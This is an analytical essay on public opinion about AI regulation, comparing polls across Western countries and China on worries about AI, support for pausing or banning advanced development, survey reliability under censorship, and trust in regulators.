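Western countries are divided over AI in a way that has little to do with income. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed nine rich countries and found that people in the English-speaking ones were consistently more negative about AI than people in Western Europe.

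| YouGov, August 2025 | Australia, Britain, Canada, US | Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring more drawbacks than benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
| Worried about AI's effect on their future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

In the four English-speaking countries, only 25% to 28% of people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% of Danes and 49% of Spaniards. The countries disagreed most about how AI had already affected job security. The share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones was −56 points in Britain and +10 in Spain.

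Ipsos also groups Britain with the US, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as more anxious countries. But the pattern extends beyond English-speaking countries. In the Melbourne study, no more than a third of people saw more benefits than risks in each of Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and France. YouGov's nine countries didn't include the Netherlands, Sweden or Finland, and including them would have made Europe look more pessimistic.

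These differences in attitudes toward AI also do not predict support for regulation. Spaniards were the most positive about AI of the nine publics in YouGov's survey, yet in its separate poll of seven EU countries they were the most likely to put regulation first.

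## What is known about opinion in China

China is the most important country missing from the surveys on AI testing. Its companies build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and more than 700 million people there were using generative AI by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*. A single party has governed China since 1949, so if Chinese and British people wanted the same checks on powerful AI, that would be good evidence that the demand doesn't depend on having an elected government.

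China is also the hardest case to measure. Many international pollsters leave it out, as Public First did in its 15-country survey of 2026. Polling there is possible, though. Public First's *Chinese parents rank UK ahead of US as top destination* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,274 adults in China about studying abroad, which the firm ran for University College London. But it may be less safe to tell a stranger how well you think the government oversees a technology it is promoting than to say you want your child to go to university, as 99.4% of the parents did.

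### Compulsory rules, but no agreement on a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 4 April, two Chinese research centres, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, had collected 566 responses to an anonymous online questionnaire about the letter. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* presents the results.

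Two of its figures seem to point in opposite directions. 90.81% supported making an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, while only 5.65% supported a six-month halt to all large-model research. The second figure is misleading by itself, because it was one of several options:

| Position on a six-month pause | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
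| Pause all large-model research | 5.65% |
| Against a pause | 30.57% |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% |

These add up to about 93%, and the published report doesn't account for the rest. Including those who chose the narrower pause, 33% favoured a pause in some form, slightly more than the 31% who opposed one. Those who thought a pause wouldn't work can't be counted on either side, since some might have supported one they expected to work.

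Among the people who opposed a pause, 82.66% (about 143 people, or a quarter of the whole sample) still supported the mandatory framework. American voters similarly chose safety standards over a ban in a poll by the AI Policy Institute.

However, the 90.81% is weak evidence about the Chinese public. The two centres say that participants came from most of China's provinces, but they don't say how they recruited them, and many participants worked in AI. Of all participants, 92% had heard of giant AI models before taking part, and 85% had used products based on them. The sample is more useful as evidence about specialists. Of the respondents who worked on large models, and who might have to comply with a framework, 81% wanted it to be mandatory.

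The question also omits most of the details a testing law would need. A "framework" might require outside experts to test a model before release, or it might require a company to appoint an ethics committee. The word "safety" is ambiguous too, because the usual Chinese word for it, *anquan*, also means security. Someone could support a mandatory framework to keep AI from producing content that threatens the state.

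### Students at two elite universities

A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, asked a more direct question about regulation. They surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, recruiting them through online forums open only to current students. Each student received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80). The main results were:

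| Statement or proposal | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the US | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
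| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |

At least 65% of the students must have both expected more good than harm from AI and wanted the government to regulate it, because the two groups are too large to overlap any less. Optimism about AI and support for regulating it also coincided in several emerging economies.

The students also ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Corvino and Li point out that American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so the ranking doesn't show a lack of concern peculiar to China. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes. The two rankings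 are consistent, because someone can think nuclear war is more likely to end humanity and still count extinction among the worst things AI could do.

Another comparison found more worry about AI among Chinese respondents than among Americans, the reverse of the usual picture. Corvino and Li asked the Chinese students a Rethink Priorities question about how much they worry in daily life about AI's effects. Among American adults, 72% worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the students. Students probably think about AI more than other adults do, so this doesn't show that China is the more worried country, but it does show how much comparisons between the two countries depend on the question asked.

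These 1,028 people attend China's two most prestigious universities. Their opinions are worth knowing because many of them will end up in influential jobs, but their support for regulation doesn't show that factory workers or farmers support it too. The students were also self-selected, since Corvino and Li recruited them through the forums, and they may have taken part out of interest in AI or for the money.

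### Larger samples, fewer questions about rules

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, has surveyed much larger groups. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compare the Academy's July 2019 survey of 4,000 people with its July 2023 survey of 5,000. The Academy's researchers picked 20 cities to represent large, medium and small ones, then filled quotas in each. They covered only adult internet users in cities, though these number 560 million.

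Between the two waves, agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, while agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell. Both changes appeared among younger and older people and among those with and without degrees. Yang and Zhang converted the answers from a five-point scale, so a 10-point rise means that the average answer moved by about half a step, not that the share of people who agreed rose by 10 percentage points. Their analysis shows growing worry among urban internet users but has no results on regulation or testing.

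More recent academic surveys do little to fill this gap. The Chinese results from Jungherr and colleagues concern military AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found agreement that AI needs regulation but almost no preference for safety over innovation.

Most other figures on Chinese opinion measure enthusiasm for AI. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but doesn't name the survey. It suggests that stronger legal safeguards are one reason for this optimism. In 2025 the communications firm Edelman reported that 87% of people in China trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Many people who like AI also want rules for it, so the 87% figure is not by itself evidence about demand for oversight.

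Edelman also found that 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their own government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans, according to *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian article based on CNN's reporting. The Chinese figures for the two questions are almost the same. An industry analyst quoted in the article thinks the Chinese public strongly trusts the government to step in if something goes wrong, which could explain the similarity. But some respondents may have answered both questions favourably because that seemed safer.

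### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification is misstating one's view because the true one seems risky or unwelcome. A direct question can't detect it, since someone hiding an opinion gives the same answer as someone who sincerely believes that answer. A list experiment avoids this problem by letting people answer without revealing their own view.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people trust the government to oversee AI. They divide 1,000 respondents at random into two halves. The first half read three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and report only *how many* are true of them, not which ones. The second half read the same three statements plus "I trust the government to oversee AI". If the first half report 1.60 true statements on average and the second half report 2.25, the added statement must account for the difference:

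share who trust the government = 2.25 − 1.60 = 0.65, or 65%

If 90% of similar people express trust when asked directly, the share falls by about 25 points, to about 65%, when answers cannot be linked to individuals.

The method has a cost in precision. With a typical spread in the counts (a standard deviation of 0.9 in each half), the margin of error on the 65% is

1.96 × √(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) ≈ 0.11

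or 11 points, while a direct question to all 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points at 90%. The secrecy is also incomplete. Someone who doesn't trust the government and doesn't own a bicycle or fit either of the other statements has to report zero, which gives them away. If such people report one instead, the experiment overstates trust.

Political scientists have used list experiments to check stated support for the Chinese government. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four in an online survey in China, each on a common question about support for the regime. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher in all four cases when people were asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported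 the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments.

Fear may not explain the whole gap, because people can also agree with a direct question out of habit, whereas with a list they only give a number. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that a 90% figure on a political question in China may include many people who don't mean it. Even allowing for these differences, at least half the population supports the Party.

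If stated support for AI regulation were inflated by the same 25 points, true support among Corvino and Li's students would be about 60%. That would still be a majority, but it would put Chinese support well below the highest figures from elsewhere instead of level with them.

### Is AI regulation sensitive enough?

Fear probably inflates support for AI regulation less than it inflates support for the Party, because a question about the Party is about loyalty, while AI regulation sounds more like a technical matter. The students' 85% can also be explained without fear. Corvino and Li cite a November 2022 poll in which 82% of American adults supported government regulation of AI, though they had nothing to fear from saying no.

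Chinese respondents also report worries about AI, even in surveys run by state bodies. In 2018 the state broadcaster China Central Television and the research arm of Tencent, a large technology company, surveyed 8,000 people, and 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). In surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, average agreement that China's AI is among the best in the world fell from about 70 points in 2019 to 60 in 2023, and more respondents agreed that it couldn't match America's.

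People also complain about AI outside surveys. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes where they do so and links the urgency of their fears about losing work to a weak labour market. Citigroup research finds that most Chinese respondents expect AI to replace many jobs, though they are more divided about whether it will replace their own.

Some complaints about AI are riskier to voice in China than others. Chinese police have publicised AI fraud themselves, including a case they released in May 2023 in which a fraudster used AI to take 4.3 million yuan from a company's legal representative in ten minutes. People who tell a pollster that they fear AI fraud are therefore repeating an official warning, while people who say that the police use facial recognition too much are criticising the authorities. A survey that asks only about "harms" or "privacy" can't show whether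 people would make the second complaint as freely as the first.

The survey asked students whether the *Chinese government* should regulate AI, which it had been doing since 2021, so anyone who said no was also disagreeing with existing policy. A student who wanted strict rules but didn't trust the government to write them had no good way to say so. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give an identifier from WeChat, China's main messaging app, to collect their payment. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of repercussions was hard to control for, and single out the questions on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States as the politically sensitive ones.

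Answers about a pause could understate support for one, because the official position favours both development and control. *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, responded to American executives' calls for a slower pace by treating the question as how to develop and govern AI effectively, not whether to. Someone giving the approved answers would support regulation and reject a halt. The surveys show roughly this pattern, so their results fit sincere agreement with the government about as well as they fit caution about disagreeing with it.

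The results give some reason to doubt that respondents hid their views out of caution. About a third of respondents in both surveys supported a pause, and so many probably would not have done so if the answer had felt dangerous. A further 21% of the students were neutral or unsure, and a few of them may have picked the middle to avoid the question. If respondents did hide their views, true support for a pause is higher than the published figures, though there is no way to tell by how much, and true support for regulation is lower. The gap between the two would then be smaller than it looks.

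### Opinions that nobody is hiding

A list experiment can show whether people are concealing a view, but not how they came to hold it. The Bulgarian article notes that China's one-party state can set an agenda without facing open criticism. Someone who has rarely heard an argument for stopping AI development may sincerely reject the idea, and would give the same answer in private.

Qian argues in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* that a worker who uses AI every day and calls it exciting may be afraid of being left behind. In the late 1990s the Chinese state closed or restructured many of its enterprises, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs. In Qian's view, people learned from this and later upheavals that adapting is the only permissible response to disruption. The Academy of Social Sciences results are compatible with this explanation. Agreement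 with "I am anxious about not keeping up with technological development" rose between 2019 and 2023, especially among people over 35 and those without degrees, and over 60% of respondents said they were actively learning about AI.

Qian's argument rests more on history than on survey data, and adaptation under pressure isn't unique to China. But it is another reason to be careful about inferring policy preferences from enthusiasm for AI. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable may see no point in telling a pollster that it should stop, but may still want it made safer.

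None of the Chinese surveys on AI described here used a list experiment. A simpler test would be to ask half the respondents whether they agree that AI needs regulation, and the other half whether they agree that the Chinese government should regulate it. Much higher agreement with the second statement would suggest that people were responding to the government rather than to AI, although some might prefer a named regulator to an unspecified one.

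### Independent of the developer, or of the state?

Even if respondents answered completely honestly, they could mean different things by "independent" testing. The term covers both a Chinese government laboratory testing a private company's model and a British government institute testing an American company's model, because both testers are independent of the developer.

In Britain, though, "independent" usually also suggests some distance from ministers. Respondents to Deltapoll's 2023 survey seem to have understood it that way, since far fewer supported testing by a government-backed institute than by independent experts. Chinese respondents may draw the same distinction, but nobody has asked them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, they strongly preferred government to technology firms, but the experiment did not compare government with a university or a panel of outside scientists.

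The difference matters because the Chinese state promotes AI as well as regulating it. Corvino and Li describe how it has given resources to leading labs at companies such as Baidu and Tencent to help them compete with Western labs. A state tester has no stake in one company's profits, but it answers to a government that wants the industry to succeed. Democratic governments have the same conflict of interest, and several fund AI companies and test their models. But they also have opposition parties, courts and a press that can challenge the tester for going easy on a national champion. In China, such criticism depends much more on the government's tolerance.

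A government laboratory can still find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, and a one-party government has as much reason as any other to keep such a model from the public. It can also order a company to withdraw a product more easily than a government that has to defend the order in court. When a danger threatens both the state and its citizens, a Chinese respondent who supports government regulation and a British respondent who supports independent testing may want much the same thing.

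Regulation and oversight are harder to tell apart in Chinese because *jianguan*, one of the words for regulation, can also mean oversight. Corvino and Li translate it as "oversight" in the name of the AI safety system that the Party leadership called for in July 2024. If an English poll asks about regulation in one question and oversight in the next, the Chinese version might use the same word in both, and respondents might not see the distinction the pollster intended. Neither meaning implies that the overseer is independent of the government.

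The distinction matters most when the state uses the AI. When Corvino and Li asked students which AI risks concerned them most, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-place votes (26.64%). The students didn't say whose surveillance they meant. Some were surely thinking of companies that collect their data, which a government regulator could restrain. But if the police run facial recognition, the government would be regulating itself. The students' 85.3% support for government regulation can't show whether they would accept that or prefer oversight by someone else.

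## Slowing, pausing or banning advanced AI development

Proposals to restrain AI differ in how much they would give up. Some rules would only constrain developers, while others would also slow their work. A pause would delay both the benefits and the dangers of more powerful systems. A ban on one type of system would give up its benefits indefinitely but could leave the rest of the industry unaffected, so a ban isn't stricter than a pause in every way.

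Americans' support for AI proposals falls as the proposals become more demanding. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,202 adults in late September 2026. It found that 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Fewer, 77%, wanted companies to slow down or stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, including 30% who chose stopping.

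The same people answered each question, so differences between samples can't explain the decline. The last step may exaggerate it, however, because respondents had to pick the option closest to their view, and some who chose slowing down might also have accepted a stop.

Most other polls ask about only one kind of proposal, and their wording and answer options differ. If 55% support a slowdown in one poll and 48% support a pause in another, the gap may reflect those differences rather than a preference for slowing over pausing.

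### Rules that constrain developers

In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 80% of EU citizens chose careful regulation of AI and 15% chose as few restrictions as possible, The Brussels Times reports. In Belgium, the figures were 80% and 18%.

The only stated drawback of careful regulation was some constraints on developers, and respondents could choose it without supporting slower progress. In the same survey, 66% of Belgians wanted the EU to work with its member states to speed up the development and take-up of AI. Since 80% wanted careful regulation, at least 46% must have wanted both.

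These answers are compatible, since someone can want hospitals to adopt AI quickly and also want the law to keep unsafe products out of them. Across the EU, 74% supported helping European companies develop AI tools that Europeans own and control, so many respondents seem to want more AI if they trust whoever controls it. The 80% figure is strong evidence that few Europeans want AI left nearly unregulated, but it barely supports the claim that they want less of it.

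### Rules that slow development

In its *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025), YouGov asked respondents whether they would give priority to effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or to the free development of technologies like AI, even if that leaves the industry less regulated. They could also answer "don't know".

YouGov researchers English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) found that a majority chose regulation in every country where they asked this question. Most of these countries were in Europe, but they also included the US and Australia. The table shows the late-2025 figures they highlight. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

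| Country | Regulation, even if slower | Free development | No opinion | Regulation, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% | 88% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 25% | 73% |

YouGov (2026) repeated the question with 4,668 adults in Britain in February 2026 and got almost the same result: 79% for regulation, 8% for free development and 13% with no opinion.

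Support for regulation was 19 points lower in Germany than in Britain, partly because of people who didn't take a side. Among those with an opinion, the gap was 15 points. Excluding people with no opinion can also reverse a comparison within a country. German men chose regulation more often than German women did, by 62% to 56%. But 30% of the women had no opinion, compared with 14% of the men, and 13% of the women preferred free development, compared with 24% of the men. Among those who took a side, 81% of women and 72% of men chose regulation.

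Liking AI doesn't seem to make people unwilling to slow it down. Of the publics English and colleagues studied, the Spanish and the Romanians felt most positive about AI, but they are far apart in the table.

Respondents may not have seen slower development as a drawback. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast would count it as another reason to choose regulation. A YouGov question about large technology companies has a similar problem. It asked whether to enforce regulations on these companies even at the risk of annoying President Trump, and 75% of Britons and 66% of Canadians said yes. English and colleagues suspect that Trump's unpopularity explains a good part of that result. Respondents who dislike him would not have minded that risk much.

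### How fast Americans want AI to develop

Accepting slower AI development in exchange for good rules is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown. American pollsters have asked about speed directly, and *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five of their polls from 2026.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Too fast, or should slow or stop | About right, or keep the current pace | Too slow, or should speed up |
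|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 55% | 37% | 7% |

In AP-NORC's poll, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast. This is a good baseline for American opinion because AP-NORC drew its respondents from a probability-based panel. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, notes that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans held this view.

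People can think AI is developing too fast without favoring any particular remedy. A teacher, for example, might think it is developing too fast for schools to cope and want more money for teacher training, without objecting to what AI companies are doing.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked what AI companies in the US should do about the speed of research and development. Among respondents, 12% said they should stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace and 7% speed up. The headline is that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. That's a fair summary, although the majority for slowing down (55%) includes the 12% who wanted to stop altogether.

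Quinnipiac interviewed people about a week later and found 77% in favour of slowing or stopping, 22 points more than CBS. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so chance can't explain it. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac attached the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" to both options. This makes stopping temporary and gives it a purpose, and 30% chose that option, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. After reading two options that involve evaluating safety, respondents could also easily take "keep developing at the current pace" to mean continuing without any evaluation, which may be why only 14% chose it.

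Quinnipiac's 77% combines support for slower development with support for safety evaluation. Respondents who would be happy with the present speed if evaluators could keep up had no answer option for that view. CBS's 55% is a better estimate of how many Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop as a goal in itself.

### A pause, in six countries

The broadest poll on a pause, run by Public First for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of the US, Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the question as a choice between pausing to reduce risks, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing in order to gain significant benefits.

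Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%. In the US, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose continuing, leaving about 21% who chose neither.

Some news reports described these figures as majorities. Digi24, for example, reported that a majority of adults in the US, Canada and Europe wanted to suspend development. In the US and Germany, supporters of a pause were the largest group but less than half. The British figure is just over half, but with a margin of error of 2.2 points, the true share could be just under half. It would have been accurate to report that more people chose a pause than chose continuing in all six countries, and that about half chose a pause.

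The words "good enough" could have raised or lowered support for a pause. Some people who fear more powerful systems may have rejected the option because they think poorly of today's, while others with no particular fears may have chosen it because they feel chatbots already do everything they need. Public First could have measured the effect by asking a random half of the sample the same question without those words.

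The option also doesn't seem to have specified how long the pause would last, what would end it or whether every country would take part. Adding an end point may make a pause more attractive. In an American survey from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The Institute campaigns for such a pause, so its wording deserves some suspicion. But its result was more than 10 points higher than Politico's 48%, which is the direction you would expect from Quinnipiac's "until" phrase.

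#### Falling behind other countries

In September 2026 some opponents of a slowdown, including President Trump, argued that it would let China get ahead. Digi24 reports that in Public First's polling, 53% of respondents in both Canada and the UK would accept their country falling behind on AI to put safety first.

This question is more demanding than most because the respondent's own country would bear the loss. But Canada and Britain are already behind the US in frontier AI, while if the US fell behind, it would lose first place, possibly to China. The British and Canadian figures therefore don't show how Americans would answer.

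Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article on the AP-NORC poll, provides some indirect evidence on attitudes to slowing AI development. About eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. People rated each aim separately and didn't have to choose between them. Still, the race with China seems to matter to too few Americans to support the argument against slowing down.

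In Britain, 51% of respondents supported a pause and 53% accepted falling behind. Many supporters of a pause would probably want one even if other countries carried on, but the published totals show only that at least 4% of respondents held both views. Some people may support a pause only if the US and China join it.

#### A week of warnings

The timing of the Politico poll was unusual. According to Social Europe, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and warned that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay calling on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. The essay came out on 12 September, and Public First started interviewing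 the next day.

About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If the head of an AI company says the industry should slow down, some people who believe that warning will probably say the same in a poll taken the next day.

The size of this effect is unknown because Public First had no earlier result from the same question. Quinnipiac polling suggests that the news didn't greatly change people's general view of AI. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But opinions about a pause may be easier to shift than opinions about AI's effect on daily life, since few people had reason to think about a pause before September.

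Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the US, told Politico that the poll fits the usual pattern of a technology panic, with few current harms but a lot of fear about future ones. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. He thinks people's fear of AI is ahead of their experience with it for now, and he expects their experience to catch up.

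The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI more are more likely to favor developing it freely. In YouGov's German survey, 26% of adults under 35 preferred free development, compared with 16% of those aged 55 and over, and the younger group also used AI much more. But Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60, according to Fortune. Respondents in Spain were among the heaviest users of AI in English and colleagues' data, yet they strongly preferred regulation to free development. More experience with AI might make people like the products more without changing their minds about whether companies should build more powerful ones.

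#### Which risks people had in mind

Support for a pause does not measure support for preventing human extinction in particular. In the US, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. At least 15% of Americans therefore saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose a pause. Others may have wanted a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, since the option mentions only "risks".

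When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A pause on developing more powerful systems would at most limit the first danger, because people can already misuse existing systems.

How often people mention extinction also depends heavily on the question. In the summer of 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. On average, 13% picked AI, one percentage point less than the share who picked bees dying out. This is consistent with the much higher figures in the Politico poll, since someone who sees a moderate risk from AI can still use all three picks on nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

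### A ban on smarter-than-human AI

In YouGov's January 2025 survey for ControlAI, 60% of British respondents favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, which summarises TIME's coverage. The survey also found 87% support for making developers prove their systems safe before release.

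At least 27% of those surveyed must have wanted proof of safety but not a ban. This fits the American pattern of support falling as the demands grow. But the order breaks down once the British results on slower development and a pause are included:

| Proposal | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation, even if it slows AI (YouGov, 2025–26) | 79% | 71% | 59% |
| Slow down or stop (CBS, September 2026) | – | 55% | – |
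| Pause (Politico, September 2026) | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI (YouGov, January 2025) | 60% | – | – |

In Britain, the ban was 9 points more popular than the pause. The wording of the two questions is a more likely explanation than a change in opinion, since the warnings of September 2026, if they had any effect, should have raised support for restraint. To support a pause, Politico's respondents had to turn down the "significant benefits" of continuing, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI would take away nothing that people already use. "Smarter-than-human" also sounds threatening, whereas "AI" includes familiar tools such as holiday-planning apps.

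The phrase is also hard to define. Slashdot readers asked what it meant. One suggested starting with Wolfram Alpha, a program that solves integrals most people couldn't, and others asked whether the standard was Stephen Hawking or the average football hooligan. A respondent who pictures a machine that outthinks every human at everything may support a ban but have no objection to a program that reads X-rays better than any doctor. A law would have to distinguish between the two, and the 60% figure doesn't show where respondents would draw the line.

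*Social Europe*'s "Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets" says a nine-country survey shows demand for rules rather than bans. This seems to conflict with the British result, but people's answers may depend on whether they have to choose between the two. ControlAI's survey measured support for proof of safety and for a ban separately, so people could back both, and at least 47% did. When the AI Policy Institute made American voters choose, most preferred safety standards to a ban. If British voters are at all similar, far fewer than 60% would choose a ban over strict safety rules.

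The table also shows that the three countries differ less on a pause than on regulation. Support for regulation that slows AI is 20 points higher in Britain than in Germany, but support for a pause is only 6 points higher. If the figures are roughly right, many of the Britons who make up that 20-point lead want regulated development to continue. But the questions were asked on different dates and worded differently, so there could be other explanations, such as the September warnings having more effect in Germany.

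### Outside Europe and the English-speaking countries

Almost all evidence on support for slowing or pausing AI comes from Europe, North America and Australia. Politico's poll, the Eurobarometer and YouGov's question on regulation did not cover Japan, South Korea or India. About 60% of South Koreans polled wanted an independent authority for generative AI, but a country can have such an authority without slowing AI development. In China, about a third of respondents in two small and unrepresentative surveys supported a six-month pause.

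Filling these gaps by assuming that other publics resemble the six in Politico's poll would be risky. Indians expect more from AI than people in most rich countries do, so they would think they had more to lose from a pause. In Japan, many people chose neither side when Deltapoll asked them about testing, so a two-option question there could produce a plurality for a pause with fairly few committed supporters.

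## Which regulators people trust

Many people who want a law to slow AI development, ban part of it or require tests don't trust the likely enforcer. *AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group Fathom, reports that the public overwhelmingly wanted guardrails but had little confidence that government or industry would deliver them.

Trust in government can fall while demand for independent oversight rises. Suppose 80 of 100 people want AI systems checked, 50 by the government and 30 by an independent body. After a scandal, 20 of the 50 stop trusting the government and favor an independent body instead. Support for a state regulator falls from 50 to 30 and support for an independent one rises from 30 to 50, but 80 people still want oversight. A pollster who asked only about the state regulator would report only the fall in support.

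People who trust the existing system may also see less need for new rules. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the report on the 47-country Melbourne survey, 69% of high earners thought existing AI rules were sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. Only 54% of high earners thought AI needed regulation, compared with at least 72% of low earners. High earners also trusted AI itself more, so satisfaction with the rules may not be the main reason fewer of them wanted regulation.

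Some Americans want AI regulated but doubt that the federal government will do enough. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 survey of US states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, 41% of respondents feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 27% who feared it would go too far.

### Trust at home and abroad

In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues count "a lot of trust" and "some trust" together. Across the countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the US and 27% China. A median of 32% distrusted their own country, and 60% distrusted China.

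Pew interviewed nobody in China, so the 27% comes entirely from foreigners.

Trust in one's own country ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India:

| Respondents in | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
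| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

In the survey where 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, 35% had heard nothing at all about AI, and another 19% didn't answer that question. At least 43% therefore belonged to one of those two groups and still trusted India to regulate AI. They were probably expressing confidence in India more than a view about AI.

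India and Greece also show how poorly trust predicts demand. India had the highest trust in Pew's survey, but in the Melbourne survey it was the only country without a majority saying that AI needs regulation. Greece had the lowest trust, yet at least 57% of Greeks wanted regulation. (The Indian samples were very different, so the contrast is only suggestive.)

Where people distrust their own authorities, they sometimes trust outside ones more. Greeks were 16 points more likely to trust the EU than Greece, and Nigerians were 33 points more likely to trust the US or China than Nigeria. But only 36% of Brazilians trusted Brazil, and even fewer trusted the EU, the US or China. In the eight EU countries surveyed besides Greece, trust in the EU and trust in the respondent's own country differed by at most nine points.

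In 19 countries, people who were mainly concerned about AI were less likely than those who were mainly excited about it to trust their own country to regulate it, although the concerned group presumably wants protection more. In Greece, 16% of the concerned group trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 51% of the excited group.

### Liking a country and trusting its regulators

Trust in a foreign regulator closely follows people's general opinion of the country. Poushter and colleagues report that in Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The Turkish figures for China were 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of people who liked the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who disliked it.

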